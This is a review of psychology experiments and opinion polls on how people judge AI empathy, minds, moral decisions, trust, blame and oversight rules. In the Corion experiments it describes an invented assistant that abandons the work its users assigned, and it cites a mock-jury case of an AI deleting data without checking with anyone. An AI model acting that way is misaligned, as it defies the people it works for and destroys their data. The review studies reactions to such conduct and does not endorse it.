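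Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that experiment as a class project with 272 people and a different AI model. On a ten-point scale, participants gave replies an average empathy rating of 9.2 when they thought a human had written them and 8.5 when they thought an AI had. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. There was a clear gap in ratings for sharing the participant's feelings and for caring about them, but the gap in ratings for understanding them was smaller and could have been due to chance.

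Judging by the average of 8.5, participants generally accepted that AI can write a kind reply. They mainly doubted that anyone shared their feelings or cared about them, and that doubt was sensible. *Why Your Brain Doesn't Trust Robot Hugs* (2026), a blog post about a paper by the psychologist A. Perry, argues that people are right to discount AI empathy because they learn nothing from it about their standing with other people. Unlike the same words from a chatbot, a sympathetic message from a friend is a sign that the friend might help next week.

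Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's at once. One commenter quoted in *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of YouTube comments on AI therapy, said that a therapist's horror at the commenter's past really started the healing. If the horror helped because it was real, a system that only produces horrified words cannot help in the same way, however well it chooses them.

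The findings on art, writing and empathy therefore don't show that people are wrong about what AI can produce. Marking down a work for its source is reasonable when the source is part of what people want from it. It can also be reasonable when the source is a clue to faults they can't see, such as invented facts in an essay. It is harder to defend for qualities anyone can check, such as whether a poem rhymes.

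### Redefining what matters

People have good reason to change their standards if they discover an old test did not measure what they cared about, as some philosophers argued about chess. But if someone raises the standard every time a machine meets it, no machine could satisfy them. Asking people beforehand what would change their minds is one way to tell these cases apart.

McCorduck's AI effect concerned intelligence. *The AI Effect* (2023), by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, reports five studies with 5,111 people that tested the other version, a shift in what people consider essential to being human. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), the idea arose when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, and Santoro and Monin noticed that conversations about it tended to turn to what AI still could not do.

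The researchers began with a list of 20 human attributes. They classed ten as "shared" with AI, including using language, using logic, remembering things and recognizing faces. They classed the other ten as "distinctive" of humans, including being moral, having a sense of humor, holding beliefs, feeling love and having relationships. To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Participants rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

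In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to rate the attributes shared with machines, such as logic, as less essential, but they did not.

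Santoro and Monin then used separate studies to test two other explanations for the effect. Reading about AI might have changed participants' ratings simply by making them think of a nonhuman thing in human terms, or participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and tried to oblige. Santoro and Monin concluded that neither explanation fully accounted for the effect. In the last study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce it.

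Santoro and Monin explain the effect with social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. On this view, AI's progress threatens people's sense of being unique, so they emphasize the traits that still set humans apart. Alternatively, readers may not feel threatened, and an article about machines that reason may simply remind them that people do more than reason.

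The results differ in an important way from moving the goalposts, though they are often described that way. To show that the goalposts had moved, researchers would have to follow an attribute from before AI had it until afterwards and find that people came to consider it less essential. Nobody in these studies saw AI acquire a sense of humor and then decided that humor was unimportant. If anything, the steady ratings for logic and language suggest that people might go on valuing humor too. The experiments also measured beliefs about what humans are, not about what AI can do, so a participant could have accepted every claim in the AI article and still shown the effect.

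All the studies took place in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use these tools routinely still feel threatened by new advances, and what people will emphasize if AI gains more of the distinctively human attributes.

People might not respond to AI's new abilities by emphasizing different human traits. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill found that when virtual assistants or robots display social and emotional skills, people tend to attribute humanlike minds to them, which changes how they see other people. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, says that people then see others as less human and become more likely to mistreat them. Santoro and Monin's participants distinguished more sharply between humans and AI, whereas Kim and McGill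 found that the distinction weakened. The results may differ because Santoro and Monin's participants read about advances in general, while Kim and McGill studied machines with emotional skills.

### Holding that ability is beside the point

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues investigated how much opposition to AI is based on principle. Moralization is the process by which a preference becomes a conviction about right and wrong.

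An initial analysis of 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 found that headlines about AI used moral language at levels comparable to those in headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. This is evidence of how journalists write about AI, but not necessarily of how their readers think about it.

They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. The share who opposed a use ranged from 6% to 44%. Most of these opponents gave answers typical of moral convictions. They said they would still oppose the use if it were proven to have great benefits and small risks, and however much or little it happened. They also said their view applied to everyone everywhere.

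If just over half of the opponents of each use answered this way, they would make up about 3% of all respondents for the least opposed use and 22% for the most opposed. The true shares may be higher, because just over half is the minimum that "most" can mean. But even for the most unpopular use, no more than 44% of the public would oppose it regardless of the consequences, and the share is probably well below that.

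The paper changed between versions, which affects how much weight this finding deserves. An early two-study version found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of four uses (art, companionship and legal AI). Another two-study version dropped the limit to three uses and reported that most opponents would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. A later version had four studies, including the headlines and a test of behavior. The latest adds the range of 6% to 44% and the questions about quantity and universality. It also concludes, more cautiously, that resistance to AI is "partly moral in nature", whereas the early version argued that moral attitudes come first and shape people's later rationalizations.

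Attitudes to the different uses were also correlated, so people who moralized AI art tended to moralize legal AI too. In a statistical analysis related to the factor analysis described earlier, a single underlying factor fitted the answers best. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues take this as evidence of a general moral feeling about AI, rather than a separate weighing of risks and benefits for each use. But someone who objects to how AI companies obtain their training data, or to the power these companies have, has a reason to oppose every use. Her answers would follow the same pattern, so a single factor can't show that the attitudes began as a feeling.

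The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days after the surveys for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People whose moralization score had been one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. The long delay makes it unlikely that they were just trying to be consistent with their earlier answers, and suggests that the survey had measured something fairly lasting. However, people who moralize AI may also have less practice with it or less confidence in it, so moral conviction may not explain the whole difference.

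In the latest version of the paper, moralizers usually defended their views in practical terms, even though most had said that practical results would not change their minds. An opponent might object to AI because it uses too much water, and remain just as opposed when she learns that the figure she had read was wrong. This shows that water was not her main reason, but she may still have been reasoning. She may have had several reasons, each sufficient on its own, or a principle that she found harder to put into words.

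Ignoring certain consequences is also a normal part of having principles. Most people would refuse to let rich defendants buy shorter sentences even if the money went to hospitals, and we don't usually accuse them of ignoring the evidence about hospitals. The Prindle Institute, an ethics center, similarly argues that a preference for human-made goods can be like a preference for fair-trade coffee. Fair-trade buyers can recognize that other coffee tastes just as good, because they choose based on whom their money supports.

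People who object to AI on principle still need to get the facts right when their objection depends on them. An illustrator may oppose image generators as theft because she believes that they paste together stored pictures. Better pictures will not and should not change her principle that nobody should steal. But she should be willing to revise her belief about how the generators work, even if she then finds other grounds for calling image generation theft. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that rejecting AI on principle could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what researchers know about AI and about moralization.

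The survey answers are also people's predictions about themselves. A respondent who says that no benefit would change her mind may not have pictured a specific one, such as a cure for her own child's disease. She may also be expressing how strongly she feels, or she may not believe that AI could ever be as beneficial as the question supposes. In that last case, her apparent principle is partly a limit belief. Surveys about particular occupations, covered in a later section, reduce this problem by describing how well the AI performs.

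### Rejecting evidence or valuing it differently

To show that people reject good evidence about what AI can do, researchers would have to present that evidence, ask people what they believe AI can do, and find that their beliefs changed less than they should have. Most of the researchers above asked about something else, such as how much people enjoyed a story or what they consider essential to being human, and people who know exactly what AI can do could have given the same answers.

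Ratings of factual correctness are harder to explain in this way. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which people rated therapy transcripts. AI transcripts scored higher for empathy when raters did not know the true source, but human transcripts scored higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness when they did. A statement is no less correct because an AI wrote it, so at least some raters seem to have let the source affect their judgment of how well the AI had done.

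Even here, the raters may not have been rejecting true evidence. Raters who know that chatbots invent facts, and who cannot check a claim about mental health, can reasonably trust the claim less when it comes from a chatbot. The evidence of prejudice would be much stronger if they had checked the claims, found them correct and still given the AI a lower score. The picture test does not provide such evidence either. Participants who credited an AI picture to a human were wrong about what AI had made, but they did not reject proof, because nobody had shown them any.

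People do not generally refuse to learn from AI's successes. In the mathematics experiments described in the previous section, people raised their estimates of ChatGPT's ability after seeing it solve a problem, sometimes by too much. But those participants were not selected for opposing AI, and committed opponents might respond differently. Researchers could test this by measuring how strongly people see AI as a moral issue, showing them a verified, unstaged success, and asking what else they now think AI can do.

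If opponents revised their estimates as much as everyone else but still wanted a human in charge, more proof of ability would be the wrong response. Officials would have to discuss the principle with them, or keep a human role where it matters most to them. If opponents hardly revised their estimates, it would be worth looking for evidence they trust more, such as tests run by people who share their concerns.

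## Experiments on perceived minds: effects on trust, blame and support for rules

A person who objects to AI on principle may do so because of a belief about minds. She might think that anyone deciding on parole must understand remorse, so a machine with no thoughts or feelings should not decide, however well its decisions turn out. Psychologists test such ideas mainly with vignette experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of a short description. If one group reads that an AI can feel, another reads that it cannot, and the two want different rules, something in the description probably caused the difference.

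### Letting a machine decide

Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), ran nine studies on decisions about life, death or liberty. In the first, people read that either a human driver or a computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car, and rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The human averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. For parole decisions, a committee averaged 3.42 and a supercomputer called CompNet averaged 1.80.

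Participants might have expected the machine to decide badly, so later studies specified its decision and the outcome. In one story, a car hits a boy, who will probably be paralyzed for life. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a machine called HealthComp decides to operate. When the boy died, participants rated the doctor's role at 2.81 and the machine's at 1.91. When he recovered, the ratings were 3.43 and 2.71. The aversion therefore doesn't depend on a bad result, though participants could infer little about the machine's reliability from one success.

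Participants also rated how capable each decision-maker was of planning and acting (agency) and of feeling (experience). CompNet averaged 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the parole committee averaged 3.88 and 3.70. Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in acceptability the difference in agency could account for. Among people who had read about the same decision-maker and rated its experience equally, each extra point of agency went with roughly 0.7 more points of acceptability. Multiplying that by the agency difference of about 1.15 points gives 0.8 points, or half of the total acceptability gap of 1.6. The table shows the same calculation for several of the stories.

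| Decision | Gap in acceptability between human and machine | Part accounted for by agency | Part accounted for by experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Surgery, the boy dies | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Surgery, the boy recovers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 (could be chance) |

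On this analysis, a perceived lack of mind accounts for most of the aversion, but the relative contributions of thinking and feeling vary greatly from story to story. The analysis also cannot show that the beliefs about minds came first. In the surgery and drone studies, participants rated acceptability before they rated the mind, so someone who disliked the machine's role could have given its mind a lower rating as a result. The study that varied the outcome of the drone strike hints at this. People credited the decision-maker with more mind when the strike succeeded (2.89 on average) than when it failed (2.56), although the outcome is not evidence of whether the decision-maker can feel pain.

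A stronger test is to change how much mind people see in the machine and check whether acceptance follows, which Bigman and Gray tried once. In their experiment, 240 people listened to a recording of HealthComp. In one version it spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, and in the other it spoke expressively and said it had them. The expressive version raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that people found an emotional machine eerie, and that this canceled out the benefit. Listeners may also not have believed that it had emotions, since 1.95 is still close to the bottom of the scale.

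Giving the machine a smaller role or a better record seemed to raise acceptance more. When 100 people could choose who should decide about the operation, 64 wanted Dr. Jones with HealthComp's advice, 32 wanted Dr. Jones alone and four wanted HealthComp alone. In another study, people had to choose either the doctor or the machine. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of participants chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% did. Most people's objection therefore seems to have been about performance. The 28% who still chose the doctor accepted a failure rate of one in four instead of one in twenty, so their objection looks more like a matter of principle.

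However, when people judged one decision-maker on its own, they rated HealthComp no more acceptable with a 95% success rate than with a 75% rate, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75%. Publishing an AI's success rate may therefore change few minds unless people have to choose between the AI and the human it would replace.

People also tend to demand that machines do much better than humans, while overestimating how well humans do. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews the evidence for this. A representative sample of Germans thought that experts would be wrong 20–30% of the time when predicting who will default on a loan or commit another crime, which is probably an underestimate. The same people wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. One exception in the review is that groups that expect human decision-makers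 to be biased against them seem to be among the least averse to machines, apparently because they are worried enough about the humans to risk relying on a machine.

### What machines supposedly miss

Some of the kidney patients in the first section feared that an AI would overlook something about their case. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) calls this concern uniqueness neglect and argues that it drives much of the reluctance to accept medical AI. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when Longoni and colleagues described the AI's care as personalized, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

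If people thought AI was bad at medicine in general, they should have objected to it treating others too. Perhaps they see other patients as standard cases and themselves as exceptions, or perhaps they worry less about other people's care. The effect of the word "personalized" is more troubling for oversight, because a company can add the word to a product without changing how the product works. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that people who worry AI will overlook what is unusual about them tend not to ask how well human doctors take it into account.

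Researchers have disputed how deep this resistance goes. In three of the experiments, participants compared two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that whenever the AI was more accurate than the human, the average was above 4 (from 4.64 to 5.97), so people preferred the AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had never claimed otherwise. Their point was that people's preference for a better provider over a worse human was weaker when the better provider was an AI than when it was a human.

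The data suggest that most people treat an AI provider as a drawback that enough accuracy can outweigh, but people differ widely. In an experiment where participants traded off the type of provider against accuracy and price, they valued a robotic provider at −30 on average, with a standard deviation of 52. If those values followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the robotic provider at equal accuracy and price.

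Outside medicine, people seem to sort tasks by whether they call for facts or feeling. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. This resembles the belief that machines cannot judge what they cannot feel. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020) describes research with over 3,000 participants, who were more receptive to AI recommendations about a product's practical qualities than about how it would taste or feel.

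But whether a task seems subjective may depend partly on how it is presented. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Boston University's summary of the research, describes an online advertisement for dating advice from an algorithm. People clicked on it more often when it claimed that quantifiable data was the best way to choose a date. Castelo and colleagues also found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed more emotionally humanlike. That result fits poorly with the failure of HealthComp's expressive voice, though people may welcome a warm machine for dating advice but not for decisions about surgery.

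People's behavior can also differ from what they say they would accept. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) observe that hundreds of millions of people use music services with algorithms that recommend songs, and that millions of Americans use dating websites with algorithms that suggest partners. Both tasks are highly subjective, but users can ignore the suggestions, which a prisoner cannot do with a parole decision. The popularity of these services shows that people accept algorithmic suggestions about matters of taste, but not that they would accept binding decisions.

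### Generosity, trust and advice

Deciding whether a machine may do a job is different from deciding whether to rely on it. Economists measure reliance with games played for money. In a dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In a trust game, the experimenters triple whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return. A player who sends $1 gets back $1.50 if the partner returns half, and nothing if the partner keeps it all. The amount sent is a measure of how far the first player trusts the second.

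Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, had 730 people play a dictator game and a trust game with robots. The robots' pictures ranged from very machinelike to very humanlike. People gave more in the dictator game to robots rated as more capable of feeling, and sent more in the trust game to robots rated as more capable of planning and self-control. But the pictures also differed in other ways, such as attractiveness, which might have affected both the ratings and how much money people gave or sent.

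Oudah and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 150 people in which they kept the picture the same and changed only the description. Participants read one sentence on whether the robot could feel pain and another on whether it could plan and control itself. They gave more to robots described as able to feel pain and put more trust in robots described as able to plan, and each effect held regardless of the other ability. This is good evidence that the descriptions made the difference, but weaker evidence that participants believed them, because someone who reads that a robot feels pain may guess that the researchers hope she will be kind to it.

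The result for trust is a little odd, because a partner that can plan and control itself could also plan to keep all the money. Greater ability is a reason to trust it only if it also means well. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, suggest that people tend to assume that a more intelligent AI does mean well. In nine studies with 3,895 participants, people inferred from an AI's intelligence that it was better at moral judgment and more motivated to act well, and these inferences affected how trustworthy and dangerous they thought it was.

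Inferring better moral judgment from intelligence is partly reasonable, because an AI that understands language better will probably also be better at recognizing what people consider cruel. But an intelligent agent can have bad aims, and its intelligence may help it pursue them more effectively. Philosophers call the idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently the orthogonality thesis. If people commonly overlook this, impressive new abilities could make them less inclined to demand oversight. The "too capable" route predicts the opposite, that people will want AI restrained because it is powerful.

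Evidence on real chatbots agrees with the results from the games but is weaker. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while people who rated it as more conscious did not (see the section on ratings). This finding is correlational, so people may have rated ChatGPT as intelligent because they already trusted it. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch their companion video, which raised ratings of language models' minds but did not make viewers agree with a model's answers more often.

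A perceived mind may also affect how trust recovers after a mistake. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 400 people worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. In most versions of the experiment, the robot fetched the wrong box three times out of ten, and then apologized, denied its mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. How well apologies and denials worked depended on how much of a mind participants saw in the robot. Participants rated the robot's mind before it made any mistakes, so the mistakes cannot have influenced the ratings, but people who see minds in robots may also differ from others in ways that affect the result. If a robot's apology restores trust, users may check its work less even though it is no more accurate than before.

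### From one assistant to a ban

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing an AI as autonomous or sentient affects people's views on policy. In four experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks up information. Some read that Corion was autonomous. It could turn itself on at any time, and when a breeze cooled the room, it stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. Some read that it was sentient, meaning that it could sense and feel, and that the breeze gave it intense pleasure. Others read that it had both capacities or neither.

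Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Participants rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general, including how harmful it might be to people and whether they supported bans on advanced AI, such as a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". The table gives the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The values for experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions of the published test statistics.

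| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: expected harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: expected harm | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | +0.12 (could be chance) | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | not tested | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

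Reading about an autonomous assistant made people think AI was more harmful in all three experiments that tested this, though the effect was smallest in the largest experiment. It did not clearly change support for bans in any of the three. Experiment 4 had a large enough sample to rule out an effect on support for bans of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

The results for sentience are inconsistent. Reading about a sentient Corion raised support for bans in experiment 2, lowered it in experiment 3 and made no difference in experiment 4. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news about ChatGPT might have changed people's reactions between experiments 2 and 3. They also wondered whether the separate labels for autonomy and sentience had confused participants in experiment 3, so they removed them for experiment 4, which found no effect. A simpler explanation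 is that sentience has little effect on support for bans and the earlier results were mostly chance. The average of the three results, weighted by sample size, is almost exactly zero.

The large average effects in the researchers' meta-analysis of all four experiments, 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience, do not contradict this, because they are not estimates of the effect on policy views. They cover all seven outcomes, including how autonomous, sentient and mindful Corion seemed, and mainly show that people who read that Corion could feel then rated it as able to feel.

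It would be easy to conclude that fear of AI does not lead people to support bans. Pauketat and colleagues did find that people who expected more harm also supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. But those correlations could exist because some people are wary of AI in every respect, and the experiments could not settle whether expecting harm makes people want bans, because the descriptions changed expected harm too little. Suppose that the whole correlation is causal. In experiment 1, autonomy raised expected harm by 0.28 standard deviations and the correlation was 0.51, so support for bans should have risen by:

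0.28 × 0.51 ≈ 0.14

The actual rise was 0.12. An experiment with 254 people cannot reliably detect an effect that small. In experiment 4, the same calculation gives an expected rise of only 0.06, which an experiment would often miss even with 1,451 people. The results therefore don't show whether fear increases support for bans or has no effect on it.

The outcome was also limited to support for bans on advanced AI. The ban questions did not cover whether a human should be able to switch Corion off, whether its maker should pay for its mistakes, or whether somebody should check its work. Someone alarmed by an assistant that drops its task to read about the wind might well want an off switch but see no reason to ban AI-enhanced humans.

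People can also support or oppose a ban for different reasons. Both autonomy and sentience made participants more inclined to think that AI deserves fair or respectful treatment. Someone who believes that AI could feel might support a ban on building sentient machines to protect people, or to protect the machines from suffering. Others might oppose a ban because they sympathize with Corion. These reactions could partly cancel out in the averages.

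### Blaming a machine that cannot pay

Liability is a form of oversight too, since a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Liability depends on whom people blame. In the short review *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019) predicted that people would hold robots responsible to the extent that the robots seem to be aware of the situation, act intentionally and have free will.

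In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US adults to act as jurors in two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Each juror divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Some of them thought it had acted independently. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and assigned no separate fault to the company.

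Under American law, an AI cannot owe damages because it is not a legal person. The researchers told the jurors this and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the company and the user. One juror had first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim of the leaked manuscript, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user.

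Suppose the loss was $100,000 and each party pays only for its own share. If the company had taken over the AI's 15%, it would have owed $55,000. Under the juror's second division it owes $30,000, and if the user has no money, that is all the victim gets. Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies and users who were careless with generative AI should instead be jointly and severally liable, which would let the victim collect the full amount they owe from either one. The victim could then collect $75,000 from the company, but would still not recover the share of the loss that the juror shifted onto the victim.

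How often blame shifts in this way depends on how jurors should have reassigned the AI's share. If the company should have taken all of it, blame counts as shifting to the victim or user in 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI. The figure falls to 27% if the share should have been split in proportion to the other parties' original shares. The lower figure is safer because the higher one assumes that the company should absorb all the AI's blame, which is a moral question. Even the lower figure may include ordinary changes of mind, because no group divided the fault twice without learning that the AI could not be liable.

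Jurors who saw more of a mind in AI were hardly more likely to blame it. The fault they assigned to the AI correlated only weakly with their ratings of AI's agency (0.12) and experience (0.11), and both correlations could be due to chance. The study rules out a strong connection between these particular measures, but it tested the prediction about awareness and free will only loosely, because jurors rated the AI systems they used in daily life, not the ones in the cases, and two thirds gave the lowest possible score on both questions about feeling. The events in each case seem to have mattered more. Jurors assigned fault to the AI in nearly 40% of their judgments about the leaked manuscript, but in under 10% of those about the weight-loss plan.

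Blame also depends on whether a human was supposed to be watching. Bonnefon and colleagues describe research on self-driving cars in which people blamed a car that crashed on its own more than they would blame a human driver for a comparable crash. When a car and its human driver both failed to prevent a crash, people usually blamed the human more. If this applies beyond driving, a human reviewer added to satisfy the public could take the blame for the AI's mistakes, including ones nobody could have caught in time.

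### How strong each link is

For beliefs about AI minds to shape demands for oversight, something has to change how people see the AI, this has to change how they feel about it, and those feelings have to affect which rules they want.

| Link | What researchers assigned at random | What they only measured |
|---|---|---|
| From a message to a perceived mind | Corion's description, the companion video, the framing of a news story | |
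| From a perceived mind to trust or acceptance | Sentences about a robot's pain and planning, HealthComp's voice | Ratings of minds in the moral decision studies and of ChatGPT |
| From a perceived mind to blame | | Ratings of everyday AI by mock jurors |
| From expected harm to support for bans | | Correlations of 0.45 to 0.58 |

Some experiments randomly assigned descriptions of an AI, but not the beliefs people formed from them, and a description usually changes several beliefs at once. Participants who read that Corion could feel, but nothing about its autonomy, rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it could not feel. The Corion described as autonomous also abandoned the work its users had given it, so people may have felt threatened by its disobedience. An assistant that used its autonomy to work out how to finish the job might have worried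 them less.

Agency seems to have opposite effects in different studies. People trusted a robot more if it could plan and control itself, and in the moral decision studies, those who saw more agency in a machine were more willing to let it decide. But people thought AI was more harmful after reading about a machine that chose its own goals. Psychologists may be counting two different things as agency, being good at a task and being free to drop it, which could explain the conflicting results. A survey that asks only how much agency AI has would group people who admire its competence with people who fear its independence.

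Descriptions of invented assistants can also change beliefs much more than messages about real ones. Describing Corion as autonomous raised its autonomy rating from about 12 to 75 out of 100, whereas the companion video about real language models raised ratings of emotional capacities by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found no effect on 529 people when a news story described a language model in human terms rather than as a computation. If a large change in how people see Corion barely affects their views on policy, a single article about a real chatbot will probably affect those views even less. Years of using a chatbot, or news of a serious accident, might have a larger effect, but none of these experiments tested that.

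Most participants in these studies came from online platforms that pay people to answer surveys, and those who read about Corion leaned somewhat liberal. This is a smaller problem for comparisons between groups than for estimates of what the public thinks, because a sample with too many liberals will still reveal a description's effect if it is the same for liberals and conservatives. If the effect differs between them, the average could be misleading.

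Experiments that question people minutes after they read one description also differ from politics, where voters hear conflicting descriptions, learn which party supports a rule and consider what it would cost them. A more realistic experiment would randomly assign people to watch a real AI agent do the same job either by following instructions or by setting its own goals along the way. Weeks later, after hearing arguments from both sides, participants would choose among rules such as human review, an off switch, liability for the developer and a ban.

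## Opinion surveys: what oversight people want and what would change it

Pollsters already ask the public about rules like these, though usually without first showing respondents an AI agent at work. Majorities favor nearly every form of oversight they are asked about. It is harder to learn which single rule people would choose, what they would give up for it, and whether their answers are related to what they think AI can and cannot do.

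### What people ask for

Several US surveys cover the main demands for oversight. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on September 24–28, 2026, by AP-NORC, a center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) is a national poll of adults released on September 30. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025. Sentience Institute has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports AIMS results from late 2024 for 1,099 adults, matched to the census.

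| Demand | What pollsters asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too quick, 8% too slow | Labow |
| A slowdown or a stop | What US AI companies should do, from four options | 47% slow down, 30% stop "until their safety can be evaluated" | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Safety standards | Requiring AI companies to meet independent standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
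| Human control | How high a priority the government should give to keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important | Labow |
| Personal control | Control over the use of AI in their own lives | About 60% want more, 17% are comfortable with what they have | Kennedy and colleagues |
| A ban | Banning the development of sentient AI | 66% support | Pauketat and colleagues |

In a Johns Hopkins survey from June 2026, over 70% of respondents, including daily users of AI, wanted a right to deal with a human. Regular use therefore doesn't seem to remove that wish.

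Much of the table's apparent rise in alarm about the pace of AI may come from how the pollsters handled people with no opinion. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast in 2023, 15 points fewer than in the 2026 AP-NORC poll. But 19% of the 2023 respondents said they were uncertain, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a view. Among people who gave a view, the share who said "too fast" was about 60% in 2023 (49 out of 81.5) and 66% in 2026 (64 out of 97).

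The AP-NORC respondents rated each goal for the government separately, so they could call human control, workers' jobs and technological innovation all very important without saying which matters more when two of them conflict. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards does mention a drawback, slower development, but that isn't a drawback for the 77% who wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway. A harder test would be to ask whether people would accept higher prices, or a Chinese lead in AI, in return for the same standards.

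*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, made people choose between policies. Most of its policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, and voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. So some of the 66% who supported a ban on sentient AI would probably choose a milder rule if they were offered one. However, the two surveys asked about different kinds of AI, and the institute decided which objection to each option was the strongest.

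"Human control" is the vaguest of the demands. Respondents might want a person to approve each decision, an off switch, laws passed by elected politicians, or just someone to complain to. A company whose executives fully controlled its AI would technically meet the demand, but it probably wouldn't satisfy most respondents, since 74% of those in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Narrower questions can also be ambiguous. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, asked people whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions "without human control". People who agree may still differ on whether a soldier must approve every strike or a commander need only approve the mission.

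### Which jobs people would hand over

People are much more willing to give AI some tasks than others. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) describes a March survey of 2,500 US adults, who were comfortable with AI proofreading and searching online but not with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. In the Pew survey, 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two thirds wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. But 74% accepted at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 61% in identifying suspects in a crime. The belief that AI cannot feel could explain the answers on faith and love, but not the answer on taxes. Doing taxes requires no feeling, though a mistake could be expensive for the taxpayer.

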